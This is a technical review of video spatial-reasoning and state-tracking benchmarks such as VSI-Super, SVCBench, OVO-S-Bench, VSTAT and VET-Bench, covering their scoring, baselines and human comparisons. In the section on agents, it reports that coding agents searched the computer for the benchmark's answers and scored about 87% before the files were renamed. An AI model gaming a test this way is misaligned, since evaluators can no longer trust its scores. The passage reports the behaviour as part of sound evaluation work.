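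The simplest program for counting needs no frames. In *PlaceTally*, Osmanli and Gong (2026) predicted the answers from the length of the video and the kind of object, using typical rates calculated from the benchmark's videos of other lengths. This scored 80.8% on hour-long videos, more than twice Cambrian-S's 35.0%. Yang, Huang and colleagues had listed the guessing baseline for counting as 0%.

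Joining many rooms into one video makes the total count easier to predict. Suppose rooms have three chairs on average, with a standard deviation of three. Guessing the average for a single room is often badly wrong. For 30 unrelated rooms, the expected total is 90 with a standard deviation of about 16, or 18%, and a guess that is off by 18% earns 70% of the credit. A model therefore needs to see less of a longer video to score well, which is the opposite of what the designers intended.

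Researchers have continued to use the benchmark since the critique. *Spatial-TTT*, published four months later, uses both VSI-Super tasks to test continual spatial sensing. On counting, its model beats all the baselines in the paper's comparison. Without a length-based baseline or a test with repeated rooms, such a lead could come from better counting or from totals that better match the length of the video.

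### Rooms filmed twice

Joining a video to itself is an artificial way to simulate a return visit, because it repeats exactly the same frames. Osmanli and Gong built a more realistic test, RevisitCount, mainly from repeat recordings of the same real rooms. In its main test set, each video joins recordings of four or six rooms and returns to some of them, often from another side. Every question is about a kind of object that reappears when the video returns to a room, and the videos average 11 minutes.

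| Method | Mean relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best blind baseline | 41.6 |
| Cambrian-S, whole video | 34.1 |
| Cambrian-S, surprise-based cuts | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, whole video | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one count per true visit, added up | 26.9 |
| PlaceTally, using Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5 |

The result for surprise-based cuts confirms that the failure in the repeat test was not limited to copied footage. But the counts were typically 8.6 times the true number, and return visits to rooms cannot explain such a large error because the videos average only 8.2 visits to 5.7 rooms. Some of the error may come from cuts in the middle of a room. Another likely cause is that Cambrian-S almost never answers "0", as the tests in *ReVSI* showed. If it reports two chairs for every segment without a chair, the total quickly becomes far too high.

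PlaceTally, Osmanli and Gong's method, groups the parts of a video by place before it receives any question. Each new part joins the place of its closest earlier match, or starts a new place if no match is close enough. When the question arrives, Qwen3.5-9B counts the objects once per place and the program adds up the counts. The method therefore satisfies the designers' rule about unknown questions and handles returns to earlier places. It works less well with a different camera, scoring 47.2% on a second set of videos where Qwen scored 55.1% from the whole video.

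Osmanli and Gong also tested a simple program on their own benchmark. It adds up the counts for all true visits and multiplies the total by 0.69, roughly the share of visits that are first visits. It scored 58.6%, close to PlaceTally. When they removed all return visits from a sample of the videos, the program's score fell to 38.5%, while PlaceTally scored 64.4%, about the same as with the returns included. Testing at only one typical rate of return would not have revealed that the program depends on that rate.

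### Long videos without edits

*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VSI-Super-Wild, an independent successor that uses no joined clips or added objects. Its source videos are 360-degree YouTube recordings of places such as streets, shops and stations, each split into four ordinary views. The benchmark has 6,980 questions on 442 of these views, which average 39 minutes and run to more than four hours. Because up to four views come from the same recording, they are less varied than 442 separate recordings would be.

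Three of its tasks are close to those of VSI-Super. Models order four objects by their first or last appearance, order four places, or count objects. The random baseline for the two ordering tasks is 25%.

| Model | Object order | Place order | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5 | 63.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 40.4 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
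| Cambrian-S-7B with frame predictor, streaming | 39.3 | 26.1 | 26.2 |

The frame predictor brought no clear benefit on natural video. Its counting score is lower than the ordinary model's, although the figure has a standard error of 8 points. These counting scores are not comparable with those on VSI-Super, because Gu and colleagues subtract the relative error from 1 instead of using ten tolerances. An answer of half the true count scores 50% under their formula and 0% under VSI-Super's.

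Most models received 128 frames, or one every 18 seconds for a video of average length, so some errors must come from objects that never appeared in the input. Cambrian-S-7B correctly answered 50.7% of the questions about first appearances but only 30.0% of those about last appearances. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to update the model's memory when an object reappears.

VSI-Super-Wild was compared with VSI-Super by asking each multiple-choice question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. Models were right less often on VSI-Super-Wild, and their answers depended more on the order of the options. VSI-Super-Wild is therefore harder, but it could still have a shortcut. The questions about object order name the objects, so the obvious check would be to test a program like NoSense that finds the first or last frame matching each name.

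## SVCBench and OVO-S-Bench: questions asked while the video plays

SVCBench (March 2026) and OVO-S-Bench (June 2026) stop the video at chosen moments and ask questions that must be answered from what has played so far. SVCBench repeats the same counting question as the count changes, whereas a single question after the video ends would check only the final answer. People score 96.1% on its main metric, compared with 37.0% for the best commercial model, 31.0% for the best open-weight model, and 18.7% for a text model without the video. On OVO-S-Bench, people score 86.6% when they watch once and 92.2% when they may go back over the video so far, so the gap between a model and people depends partly on which viewing rule the people followed.

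### Eight kinds of count

SVCBench, first named *VCBench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), uses counting to test whether a model keeps its state up to date. Its 406 videos include room tours, first-person recordings, sports, driving and computer simulations. Annotators went through the videos frame by frame and marked 10,071 moments when an event happened or the objects in view changed. The benchmark has 1,000 questions and 4,576 query points, the moments when a model must answer. Most questions have three to eight query points, and the right answer at each depends only on what has happened by then.

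| Count | Typical question | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible now | How many chairs are visible at this moment? | 81 |
| Recent change | How many chairs have appeared in the past 5 seconds? | 98 |
| Different objects | How many different sofas have appeared so far? | 289 |
| New objects | How many chairs that never appeared before have appeared in the past 4 seconds? | 78 |
| Brief actions | How many times has a certain action happened so far? | 203 |
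| Scene changes | How many scene changes have there been so far? | 48 |
| Activities | How many separate stretches of an activity have there been so far? | 147 |
| Action cycles | How many triangles has the person drawn in the air so far? | 56 |

Suppose a camera shows three chairs, turns to a blank wall, then turns back to show the same three chairs and a fourth. While it faces the wall, no chairs are visible, but three have appeared so far. When it turns back, the number visible rises from zero to four within a few seconds, but only one of those chairs is new. A model that doesn't recognize the first three will count seven different chairs instead of four.

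The recent-change questions ask how many objects have appeared, but the correct answer is the net change in the number visible. If one chair enters the view as another leaves, the net change is 0, although one chair has appeared. The trained human raters scored 100% on these questions, so such cases may be rare, or the raters may have known which reading was intended.

The rules for events are stricter. A brief action lasts less than a second and counts only when complete. A hard cut between scenes counts as a scene change, but a fade does not. An activity has a clear beginning and end, but viewers often have to understand what is happening to find them. An action cycle runs from a starting posture through a movement and back to that posture. Long videos of repeated movements are scarce, so Liu and colleagues looped 56 short clips into videos of two to three minutes, averaging 71 cycles each.

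### Three scores for a series of answers

The main metric, Gaussian precision accuracy, gives partial credit that falls quickly as the error grows. For an answer p and a true count g, the score at one query point is

exp(−(p − g)² / (2σ²)), where σ = 0.05 × max(g, 1)

The score for a question is the average over its query points. If the true count is 14, σ is 0.7, so an answer of 13 scores 0.36 and an answer of 12 scores 0.02. Mean relative accuracy would give them 0.9 and 0.8. For small counts, the metric gives almost no credit unless the answer is exact. An answer that is off by one scores 0.61 when the true count is 20, but only 0.0003 when it is 5.

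This strictness explains only a small part of the gap between models and people. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled σ, Gemini 3 Flash's overall score rose from 37.0% to 43.2%, and the models' ranking barely changed.

The other two metrics compare each answer with the one before it. Monotonicity consistency applies to totals that can never fall, such as the number of different sofas seen so far. It is the share of steps between query points that come before the model's answer first drops. Update direction accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's answer changes in the same direction as the true count, or stays the same when the true count does.

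In this example, a question about different chairs has four query points:

| | Answers | Precision | Consistency | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 2, 5, 5, 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A model that sees the video | 2, 4, 3, 13 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always "2" | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| One more each time | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The model's answer drops on its second step, so it gets consistency credit for only one of three steps. Both rules that ignore the video get full marks for consistency, and the rule that adds one each time matches the model's direction score. High consistency and direction scores are therefore evidence of tracking only if precision is also high.

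### What a model scores without the video

The table gives precision scores for people, the text model GPT-4 Turbo given no video, and four multimodal models. The overall score weights each question equally, so questions about different objects and brief actions make up almost half of it.

| Count | People | GPT-4 Turbo, blind | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
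| Visible now | 96.7 | 15.7 | 44.3 | 26.6 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Recent change | 100.0 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 20.4 |
| Different objects | 94.5 | 15.8 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 34.2 | 23.8 |
| New objects | 100.0 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 35.9 | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Brief actions | 94.9 | 13.1 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 9.5 |
| Scene changes | 98.3 | 23.6 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 36.9 | 13.3 |
| Activities | 97.0 | 21.9 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 11.0 |
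| Action cycles | 93.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 96.1 | 18.7 | 37.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 19.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash closes 24% of the gap between the blind and human scores. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 scores 36.2%, too close to Gemini's score to rank the two on 1,000 questions. The small open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B scores 31.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4. These tests predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

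On new objects, the blind model beats 9 of the 14 models that see the video, including GPT-5.4. These questions cover only a few seconds, so the right answer is often a small number such as 1, which is easy to guess. With only 78 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points, so Gemini's 5-point lead over the blind model could be due to chance. Doubao's score of 69.2% is clearly higher than the blind model's.

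Qwen2.5-VL-7B matches the blind model overall but scores lower on brief actions, scene changes and activities. Another open-weight model, Molmo2-8B, scores only 8.5% overall. A model that counts but misses most events can easily do worse than one that guesses a typical number. Liu and colleagues observed that small models often answer "0".

The blind model's consistency score is 95.7%, higher than that of any model with the video. This may be because it repeats its answer. The prompt includes the phrase "up to this moment" but not the time, so a blind model receives the same text at every query point. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the score to the text model having learned that running totals should rise. Repetition is a simpler explanation, and the blind model's direction score of 4.3% supports it, since a model that applied such knowledge would have raised its answers.

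The low direction score also shows that the designers chose query points so that the true count changed on nearly all steps, since repeating an answer is correct whenever the count stays the same. On running totals, a program that added one each time would score 100% on consistency and probably over 90% on direction. No model reaches either figure overall.

A model's count can drop from one query point to the next without the model having forgotten anything. Except for four models built for streaming, each model starts afresh at every query point, with frames from the whole video so far and no running total. Most get 64 frames, which spread further apart as the video goes on, so a later set may leave out a chair that an earlier set included. The drop then shows that two separate estimates disagree.

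### A printed counter and a turning camera

Action cycles are by far the hardest thing for models to count. Liu and colleagues reran the 56 questions on Gemini 3 Flash with the running total printed in the corner of the frames, and its precision rose from 3.9% to 81.8%. They conclude that the model can keep a running count but can't see where one cycle ends and the next begins.

The test doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. With the total on screen, Gemini can read the number in the last frame instead of keeping a count. The test does rule out a problem with the question or the answer format, since Gemini answers well when the number is available. Some of the remaining errors may come from frame sampling. In the published examples, the query point falls exactly at the end of a cycle, so the last sampled frame may still show the previous total.

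The cycles are also hard to see in the models' input. By the end of an average video with 71 cycles, a model given 64 frames has less than one frame per cycle. According to the paper, Gemini 3 Flash received one frame per second, or about two per cycle, but the code page from Liu and colleagues lists 64 frames for Gemini as well. Two frames may be enough to show that someone is drawing triangles in the air, but not to count the triangles.

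Liu and colleagues tested whether more frames help by running Qwen2.5-VL-7B at rates from one frame every two seconds to four per second. Its score on action cycles stayed between 0.0% and 0.1%. Because the model is so weak at this task, the result is weak evidence about how Gemini would perform at four frames per second. Gemini also scored only 2.9% on 50 natural videos of repeated movements, compared with 91.5% for people, so the looped clips don't explain the low scores.

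The other controlled test checks whether models recount objects that leave the view and return, as Cambrian-S did when its videos repeated. Liu and colleagues showed three general-purpose models a room with a single bench, filmed by a camera that turns in place 60 times. At each query point, the models were asked how many different benches had appeared, and the correct answer was always 1.

| | Turns 1–10 | By turn 60 |
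|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 71.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5 | 23.8 |
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly count the returning bench as a new one. When the true count is 1, any other whole number scores almost zero, so the table shows the share of correct answers but not how far off the others were. Sampling fewer frames per turn may contribute to the decline. Over 60 turns, 64 frames is about one per turn, too few to show the camera turning and returning to the same place. The test also uses only one scene, and a model that always answered "1" would pass it.

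The main benchmark shows a milder version of the same decline. Gemini's precision in counting the different objects that have appeared so far falls from 42.3% in the first third of a question's query points to 29.1% in the last third, while its precision in counting the objects visible now stays at about 44%. Keeping a list of what has appeared seems to get harder as the list grows, but larger totals are also harder to guess, so the fall doesn't measure memory alone.

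### People who watch once and people who can go back

SVCBench's human baseline comes from three trained raters, one per video, who paused at each query point and could not rewatch anything. By contrast, most of the models received frames from the whole video so far at each query. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how well those models would do on a live stream.

The raters probably also had an advantage over the streaming models, which received the question only at the query point. To count 48 triangles accurately in one viewing, the raters must have known from early on what to count. Letting them rewatch the video could add at most 3.9 points to their score of 96.1%, so the no-rewatching rule makes little difference on SVCBench.

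Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OVO-S-Bench*, measured how much such a rule can matter. Their benchmark has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about space on 348 videos, including room tours, first-person recordings, walks and drives. Twelve annotators wrote the questions by hand, and for each one they marked the query point and the stretch of video that contains the evidence. The average question comes 8.8 minutes into the video. The questions fall into four levels:

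- **Current view:** for example, how far the camera is from a nightstand. The evidence typically lasts 2 seconds.
- **Earlier views:** for example, how many times the same hallway has appeared. The typical evidence spans 37 seconds.
- **Imagined changes and routes:** for example, whether a painting would fit through a doorway if someone turned it upright, or how to get round a blocked path. The evidence again typically lasts 2 seconds.
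- **Whole layout:** for example, which of four maps matches the route of a car. The typical evidence spans almost five minutes.

People took the test under two rules. The first let them watch the video once, up to the query point. The second, which the paper calls prefix access, also let them replay anything before that point. The table combines their results with model scores from the project page by Li, Liu and colleagues.

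| | Current view | Earlier views | Changes and routes | Whole layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 38.4 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| FluxMem, single pass | 43.0 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 40.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open-weight) | 52.5 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9 | 64.0 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
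| People, watching once | 93.2 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| People, able to go back | 97.0 | 86.2 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 92.2 |

People score 5.6 points higher overall when they can go back through the video. The gain is smallest for questions about the current view (3.8 points) and largest for questions about the whole layout (10 points), which require combining evidence from several minutes of video. The models' overall scores give each level equal weight, but the human scores apparently don't. With equal weights, people would score about 85.0% without going back and 91.6% with it, a difference of 6.7 points.

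The choice of human baseline changes how far behind a model appears. The project page compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with people who watched once and reports a gap of 27 points. The current version of the paper compares it with people who could go back through the video, which widens the gap to 33 points. The second comparison matches access more closely, because Gemini received the question together with 128 evenly spaced frames from the video so far and could look at any of them when answering. On the normalised score, Gemini covers 50% of the distance from random choice to people who watched once, and 46% of the distance to people who could go back.

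The question text alone explains little of Gemini's result. Without any frames, GPT-5.4 scores 6 points above chance overall. It does much better on some tasks, such as finding a way round a blocked path described in the question, where it scores 63.6% against 25% for chance, though on only 22 questions. On questions about which object has newly appeared, it scores 9.5%, which is below chance. The designers had used a text-only model to find guessable questions, which they then revised or dropped, so the most plausible-sounding option is now often wrong. On the new-object questions, choosing at random among the three options GPT-5.4 didn't pick would score about 30%.

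### Matching models to the right viewing rule

Even when people can go back in the video, comparing them with Gemini is imperfect, because they have the whole video and Gemini has only about one frame every four seconds. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that missing frames are not the main problem. When they gave eight other models 128 frames taken only from the parts of the video marked as evidence, none gained more than 1.1 points overall.

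The detailed results cast doubt on that test. Two of the models, VST-7B-RL and RoboBrain2.5-NV-8B, have exactly the same score, to two decimal places, on all four levels with the evidence frames as with evenly spaced ones. This is very unlikely unless they received the same frames both times. A separate test adds to the doubt. With 16 frames from the last four seconds, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 49.9% to 60.7% on questions about the current view. With frames from the evidence, which for these questions is also short and close to the query point, it scored only 50.2%. It is therefore still unclear how much of the gap comes from missing frames.

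Seven of the 38 tested models are more comparable to people who watch the video once, because they process its frames in order, at one or two frames per second, and store a compressed memory of them without access to the question. FluxMem, the best of the seven, scores 44.7%, 42 points below the human baseline for a single viewing.

On SVCBench, a model that processes the video in a single pass can lose accuracy at later query points. StreamingVLM, one of these seven models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, both score 19.1% overall. But StreamingVLM's score falls from 24.5% in the first half of a question's query points to 13.5% in the second half, while the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gets frames from the whole video each time, falls only from 21.5% to 17.0%.

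Li, Liu and colleagues report that 13 of 15 specialized models do worse on OVO-S-Bench than the general models they started from. The viewing rule partly explains the results for the five streaming models in that comparison, because the general models could use the question while looking at frames from the whole video so far. StreamingVLM loses 1.1 points, or 9% of its starting model's lead over random choice. People also lose 9% of their lead when they can't go back in the video. Two other streaming models, FluxMem and HERMES, score slightly higher than their starting model despite the stricter rule. Flash-VStream loses 18 points and scores below random choice, which suggests that many of its replies contained no readable option letter.

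The comparison is fairer for models fine-tuned on spatial questions, since they and their starting models were tested under the same rule. VST-7B-RL scored 2.0 points below its starting model, Spatial-TTT 3.5 below and Spatial-MLLM 7.7 below. Cambrian-S-7B, which scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench, scores 36.8% on OVO-S-Bench, about the same as GPT-5.4 with the text alone. Almost half of the questions are about room tours, so unfamiliar outdoor scenes can't fully explain the lower score. On questions about the whole layout, Cambrian-S scores 29.9%, less than three points above random choice.

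## VSTAT: following a changing state through a whole video

VSTAT tests whether a model can track something that changes throughout a video, such as the position of a hidden ball or the number of shots each basketball player has made. Yu and colleagues released it in June 2026 with 1,500 questions about 834 clips. People score 90.5%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 44.4%. Always giving the most common answer scores 37.9%, and every open-weight model scores below that.

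Yu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is perception, because Gemini solves simple games perfectly from a written description but not from video. Later results on VET-Bench, a smaller benchmark built around the shell game, complicate this conclusion. Some newer models solve short games on video when they reason step by step, but one of them does no better than chance when it must answer immediately.

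### Questions that no single frame can answer

VSTAT's questions, including those about the shell game, are designed so that neither a few frames nor the end of the clip gives the answer. In the book clips, a reader turns pages forward and back, and the viewer must calculate the net number of pages turned. In the basketball clips, several players shoot while the camera moves, so finding who made the most shots requires a running total for each player.

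Yu and colleagues made 450 of the clips with the 3D program Blender, took 304 from YouTube and filmed 80 themselves. Most clips last less than 30 seconds. The team wrote the answers by hand, checked each at least twice, and dropped questions that reviewers still found ambiguous.

VSTAT scores numerical questions, which have no answer options, by mean relative accuracy. The rest are multiple choice, with wrong options that a tracking mistake could produce. If a model could pick the right option without the video, the team rewrote the options.

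Each question has a label for what the viewer must track: a count, a location or an attribute, such as a letter or a color. Another label describes how much the viewer has to remember and in what form:

| Structure | What the viewer must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One value | The net number of pages turned |
| Sequence | Values in order | The word someone types on a keyboard |
| Set | A group in any order | Which two keys on a number pad nobody pressed |
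| Dictionary | A value for each person or object | The number of shots each player made |

The page-turning question is therefore labelled as an atomic count, and the typing question as a sequence of attributes. Other labels record what makes a clip visually difficult, such as a moving camera, hidden objects or several objects that look the same.

### Results by source and type of question

The table shows a selection of results, with the Gemini models at their low thinking setting. The random baseline covers only the multiple-choice questions.

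| | Overall | YouTube | Blender | Filmed by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5 | 86.5 | 98.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.8 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Frequency baseline | 37.9 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B (open-weight) | 35.1 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Molmo2-4B (open-weight) | 34.4 | 32.4 | 37.1 | 34.7 |
| Cambrian-S-7B (open-weight) | 34.2 | 32.5 | 39.6 | 18.7 |
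| Qwen3-VL-8B (open-weight) | 33.2 | 36.9 | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Random baseline | 26.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 26.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro closes only 12% of the gap between the frequency baseline and human performance. Gemini 3 Flash scores less than 2 points above the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. All the open-weight models score below the baseline overall, even with the best of four frame budgets, though LLaVA-OneVision-2 beats it on YouTube clips and Cambrian-S beats it on Blender clips.

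The overall Gemini scores may be too high. For people and all the open-weight models, the overall score matches an average of the scores for each video source, weighted about 57% for YouTube clips, 37% for Blender clips and 6% for the team's own clips, according to their share of the questions. With the same weights, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 41.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 37.1%, just below the baseline. Either some of the Gemini figures are wrong, or the overall scores and the breakdown by video source cover different questions.

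Venkatraman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Self-Distillation*, retested the open-weight models in September and broke the scores down by label:

| | Count | Location | Attribute | Atomic | Sequence | Set | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 33.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 39.7 | 37.5 | 28.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 27.7 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
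| Cambrian-S-7B | 34.2 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 31.0 | 39.8 | 32.3 |

Of the four structures, these models come closest to human scores on sequences, mostly because people find sequences harder. The gap is widest on dictionaries, where people score 92.4% and none of the three models reaches 33%. Molmo2-8B scored 36.0% overall in this retest, up from 34.0% in the original test, so the ranking of the leading open-weight models is not reliable.

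The published results for commercial models stop at Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

### How a model can see the video and lose to a constant answer

A model that misses some events can easily score below one that doesn't use the video. Suppose half the basketball clips in a set contain four shots, a quarter contain five and a quarter contain six. A model that detects each shot 80% of the time, and never counts one that didn't happen, will detect all four shots in only 41% of the four-shot clips (0.8⁴). Over the whole set, its count is exactly right 35% of the time, while always answering "4" is right 50% of the time. The model also scores lower on mean relative accuracy, with 62% against 75% for the constant answer.

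The constant answer is also chosen using the answer key, which is not given to the model. Yu and colleagues choose it separately for each type of question, which raises the baseline further.

A score below 37.9% is no evidence of successful tracking, since a guesser with the answer key could do better, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of the video. Yu and colleagues don't report a blind baseline, in which each model answers without the video, so we can't tell how much the video helps.

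A training experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues provides indirect evidence that LLaVA-OneVision-2 uses some information from the frames. They had the model describe 300 generated clips from 12 frames each and trained it, without correct answers, to match the probabilities it gave the same words when it had 24 frames. Its VSTAT score rose from 34.8% to 37.4%, still just under the frequency baseline. It also improved on questions where the most common answer is wrong, so better guessing can't explain the whole gain.

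### The people behind the 90.5%

The people who took the test included some of the benchmark's authors, but nobody answered a question if they had contributed it or its video. They could watch a clip as often as they liked before giving a single final answer, and they never saw the answer key.

Under these rules, the human score measures whether people can solve the questions with time and care, rather than what they can follow in one viewing. Someone who loses track of the cup can replay the clip and watch only that cup. Members of a team that designs tracking tests may also be better at them than most people, and more willing to keep trying.

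Question selection may also have raised the human score. Reviewers removed questions they could not agree on, probably including some that people would have answered wrongly. On the remaining questions, people scored 98.0% for the Blender clips but only 86.5% for YouTube. Real scenes may be harder to follow, or their hand-labeled answers may contain more mistakes.

None of this could close a 46-point gap, but it does affect the comparison with a model that receives one frame per second and can't go back for more frames. On SVCBench, raters watched only once and still scored 96.1%, which is better evidence that people can track changes as they happen.

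### Slow motion and written transcripts

Yu and colleagues first tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro fails because it misses brief events. Gemini's frames are one second apart, and some events in the Blender clips last only 0.2 seconds. The team made 5-second versions of some simple clips and repeated every frame five times, so that each event lasted at least a second. Gemini's score rose from 51.4% to 53.6%, against a frequency baseline of 39.2%.

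Events that fall between frames therefore seem to explain little of the gap on these clips, but Gemini may still need more frames of each event. Slowing a video down five times has the same effect as taking five frames per second from the original, which guarantees only one frame of the shortest events. A single frame may show two cups partway through a swap without showing where each came from.

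The next experiment replaced the video with text. For three simple Blender tasks, people wrote down what was visible and what happened at each step. One task shows a die rolling across a surface and asks how often the pink face landed on the bottom. The transcript gives the direction of each roll and the three faces visible after it. The bottom face is never visible, so the model has to work out which face is opposite pink and count how often that face is on top.

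Gemini solved the transcribed tasks perfectly. With video, it scored well below that on 5-second clips and about at chance on clips longer than 10 seconds. Gemini can therefore do the reasoning these tasks require when it has an accurate list of events. Printing a running total on the frames in SVCBench had a similar effect to transcription.

However, the transcript does more than make the picture clear, because its writer had already decided when each event began and ended, what happened, and which object was involved. Yu and colleagues call all of this perception, but the experiment does not separate failing to notice a movement from failing to recognize the same cup a second later.

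An older benchmark, *MET-Bench* (2025), has a shell game that shows each swap in a still image, so the model doesn't need to follow motion. Another version gives the swaps in text, such as "1 swap 3". Models evidently couldn't track the ball reliably from the images. They did far better with text on this benchmark as well, but *MET-Bench* attributes the difference mainly to visual reasoning.

### Errors in Gemini's written reasoning

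Yu and colleagues also compared Gemini's written reasoning with the videos, using 70 questions chosen to cover every category of clip. They sorted the failures into three groups:

- **Event recognition:** Gemini misreads what happened. In one shell game, it wrote that the left and right cups had swapped when the center and right ones had.
- **Entity association:** Gemini confuses one object or person with another. In a volleyball clip, it recognized each touch of the ball but gave the same player a different shirt number each time.
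- **State update:** Gemini describes the event correctly but doesn't apply it. It wrote that the center and right cups had swapped, with the target in the center, and then left the target in the center.

More than half of the failures were in event recognition, and few were in state update. This fits the transcript result, but the counts rely on Gemini's description of its own reasoning, as they did in the error review for VSI-Bench. Early mistakes can also make later ones hard to detect. If Gemini gets the first swap wrong, the rest of its reasoning starts from the wrong cup, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether it would have tracked the right one.

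More thinking did not improve the models' scores. Between low and high thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44.4% to 43.9% and Gemini 3 Flash from 39.8% to 38.8%. Turning thinking on lowered InternVL3.5-8B from 30.6% to 30.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 33.2% to 28.2%. Only the drop for Qwen3-VL-8B is clearly larger than chance would explain, so thinking made no measurable difference for the other three models.

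A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunities to add events that never happened. On a question about how many different basketball players attempted a shot, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 3 at the low thinking setting. At the high setting, it reported extra shots, divided the players by shoe color and answered 4. The Gemini tests compared only low and high thinking, so they don't show how the models would perform without thinking.

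### Agents on 39 questions

A model that can't follow a video directly might still write a program to analyze it. Yu and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as well as AVP, an agent that chooses which parts of a video Gemini should inspect. They used only one question from each of 39 categories because the coding agents were slow and expensive.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
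| Codex with GPT-5 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 52.6 |
| Frequency baseline on these 39 questions | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with AVP | 43.6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6 |

The paper concludes that the agents are near chance. But the frequency baseline is 13 points higher on this sample than on the full benchmark, and such a baseline tends to rise when the sample is small. It is the score from always giving the sample's most common answer, so it goes up if any answer happens to be unusually common in that sample.

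Suppose a test has four options and each is correct equally often in the long run. No constant answer can then beat 25% on new questions. In a sample of four questions, though, the most common correct letter will account for 53% of the answers on average. In a sample of 20 it will account for about 37%, and in one of 300 about 28%. With a single question, the baseline is always 100%. In symbols, if pᵢ is the true share of answer i and p̂ᵢ is its share in the sample, then

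E[maxᵢ p̂ᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ pᵢ

where E is the average over many samples. The same effect slightly raises the baseline on the full benchmark, because some kinds of clip are rare. Only three clips, for example, show the game in which viewers follow a few highlighted balls among identical ones.

Yu and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those on the full benchmark, but say that comparisons within the table are valid. The agents and Gemini answered the same 39 questions, but only the baseline was calculated from the correct answers to them. A fairer baseline would take the most common answers from the other 1,461 questions and apply them to these 39, much as Xie and colleagues did for DataVista by holding out groups of videos.

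The margin of error is also about 16 points either way for a score near 50%, so the trial can't show that the agents are no better than guessing, or which agent is best. It does show that none of them came close to solving the questions.

The agents' records are more informative than the scores. In one task, the agents had to give rider 14's position at the end of a horse race. The correct answer was twentieth. Claude Code worked for 37.5 minutes and used 11.3 million tokens. It matched the color of a saddle towel to the starting gate and answered second. AVP took 52 seconds, settled on its first impression and answered fifth.

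Coding agents, unlike ordinary models, can search the computer for the answers. In early runs, they searched for the video's name and the question, found the answers and scored about 87%. Yu and colleagues then gave each agent only the question and a renamed copy of the video, and checked the records for further attempts to find the answers.

### VET-Bench and the shell game

Liu and Lee (2026) introduced VET-Bench, a narrower test than VSTAT, in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, published in March, three months before VSTAT. VET-Bench has 50 animated videos of a ball under one of three identical cups and 50 of a playing card that turns face down among two others. Each video has five two-second swaps, so even a model that takes one frame per second gets two frames per swap.

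Every model tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got 34%, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 30%. Most models were almost perfect when there were no swaps, but their performance dropped sharply after a single swap. The Gemini 3 models sometimes failed even without swaps, because they described a series of swaps that had not taken place.

Models had appeared much better at this game on an existing benchmark, the Perception Test. Liu and Lee found that some of its filmed cup games used transparent or differently shaped cups, and a few videos ended with someone lifting the cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full dataset but 31% on the 65 videos with three identical cups, at least one swap and no such clues.

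VET-Bench is a cleaner test than VSTAT because it has only one thing to track and chance accuracy is easy to calculate. It is also far less varied. VSTAT includes a shell game with a rotating camera, but a model that mastered VET-Bench could still be unable to count passes in a soccer match.

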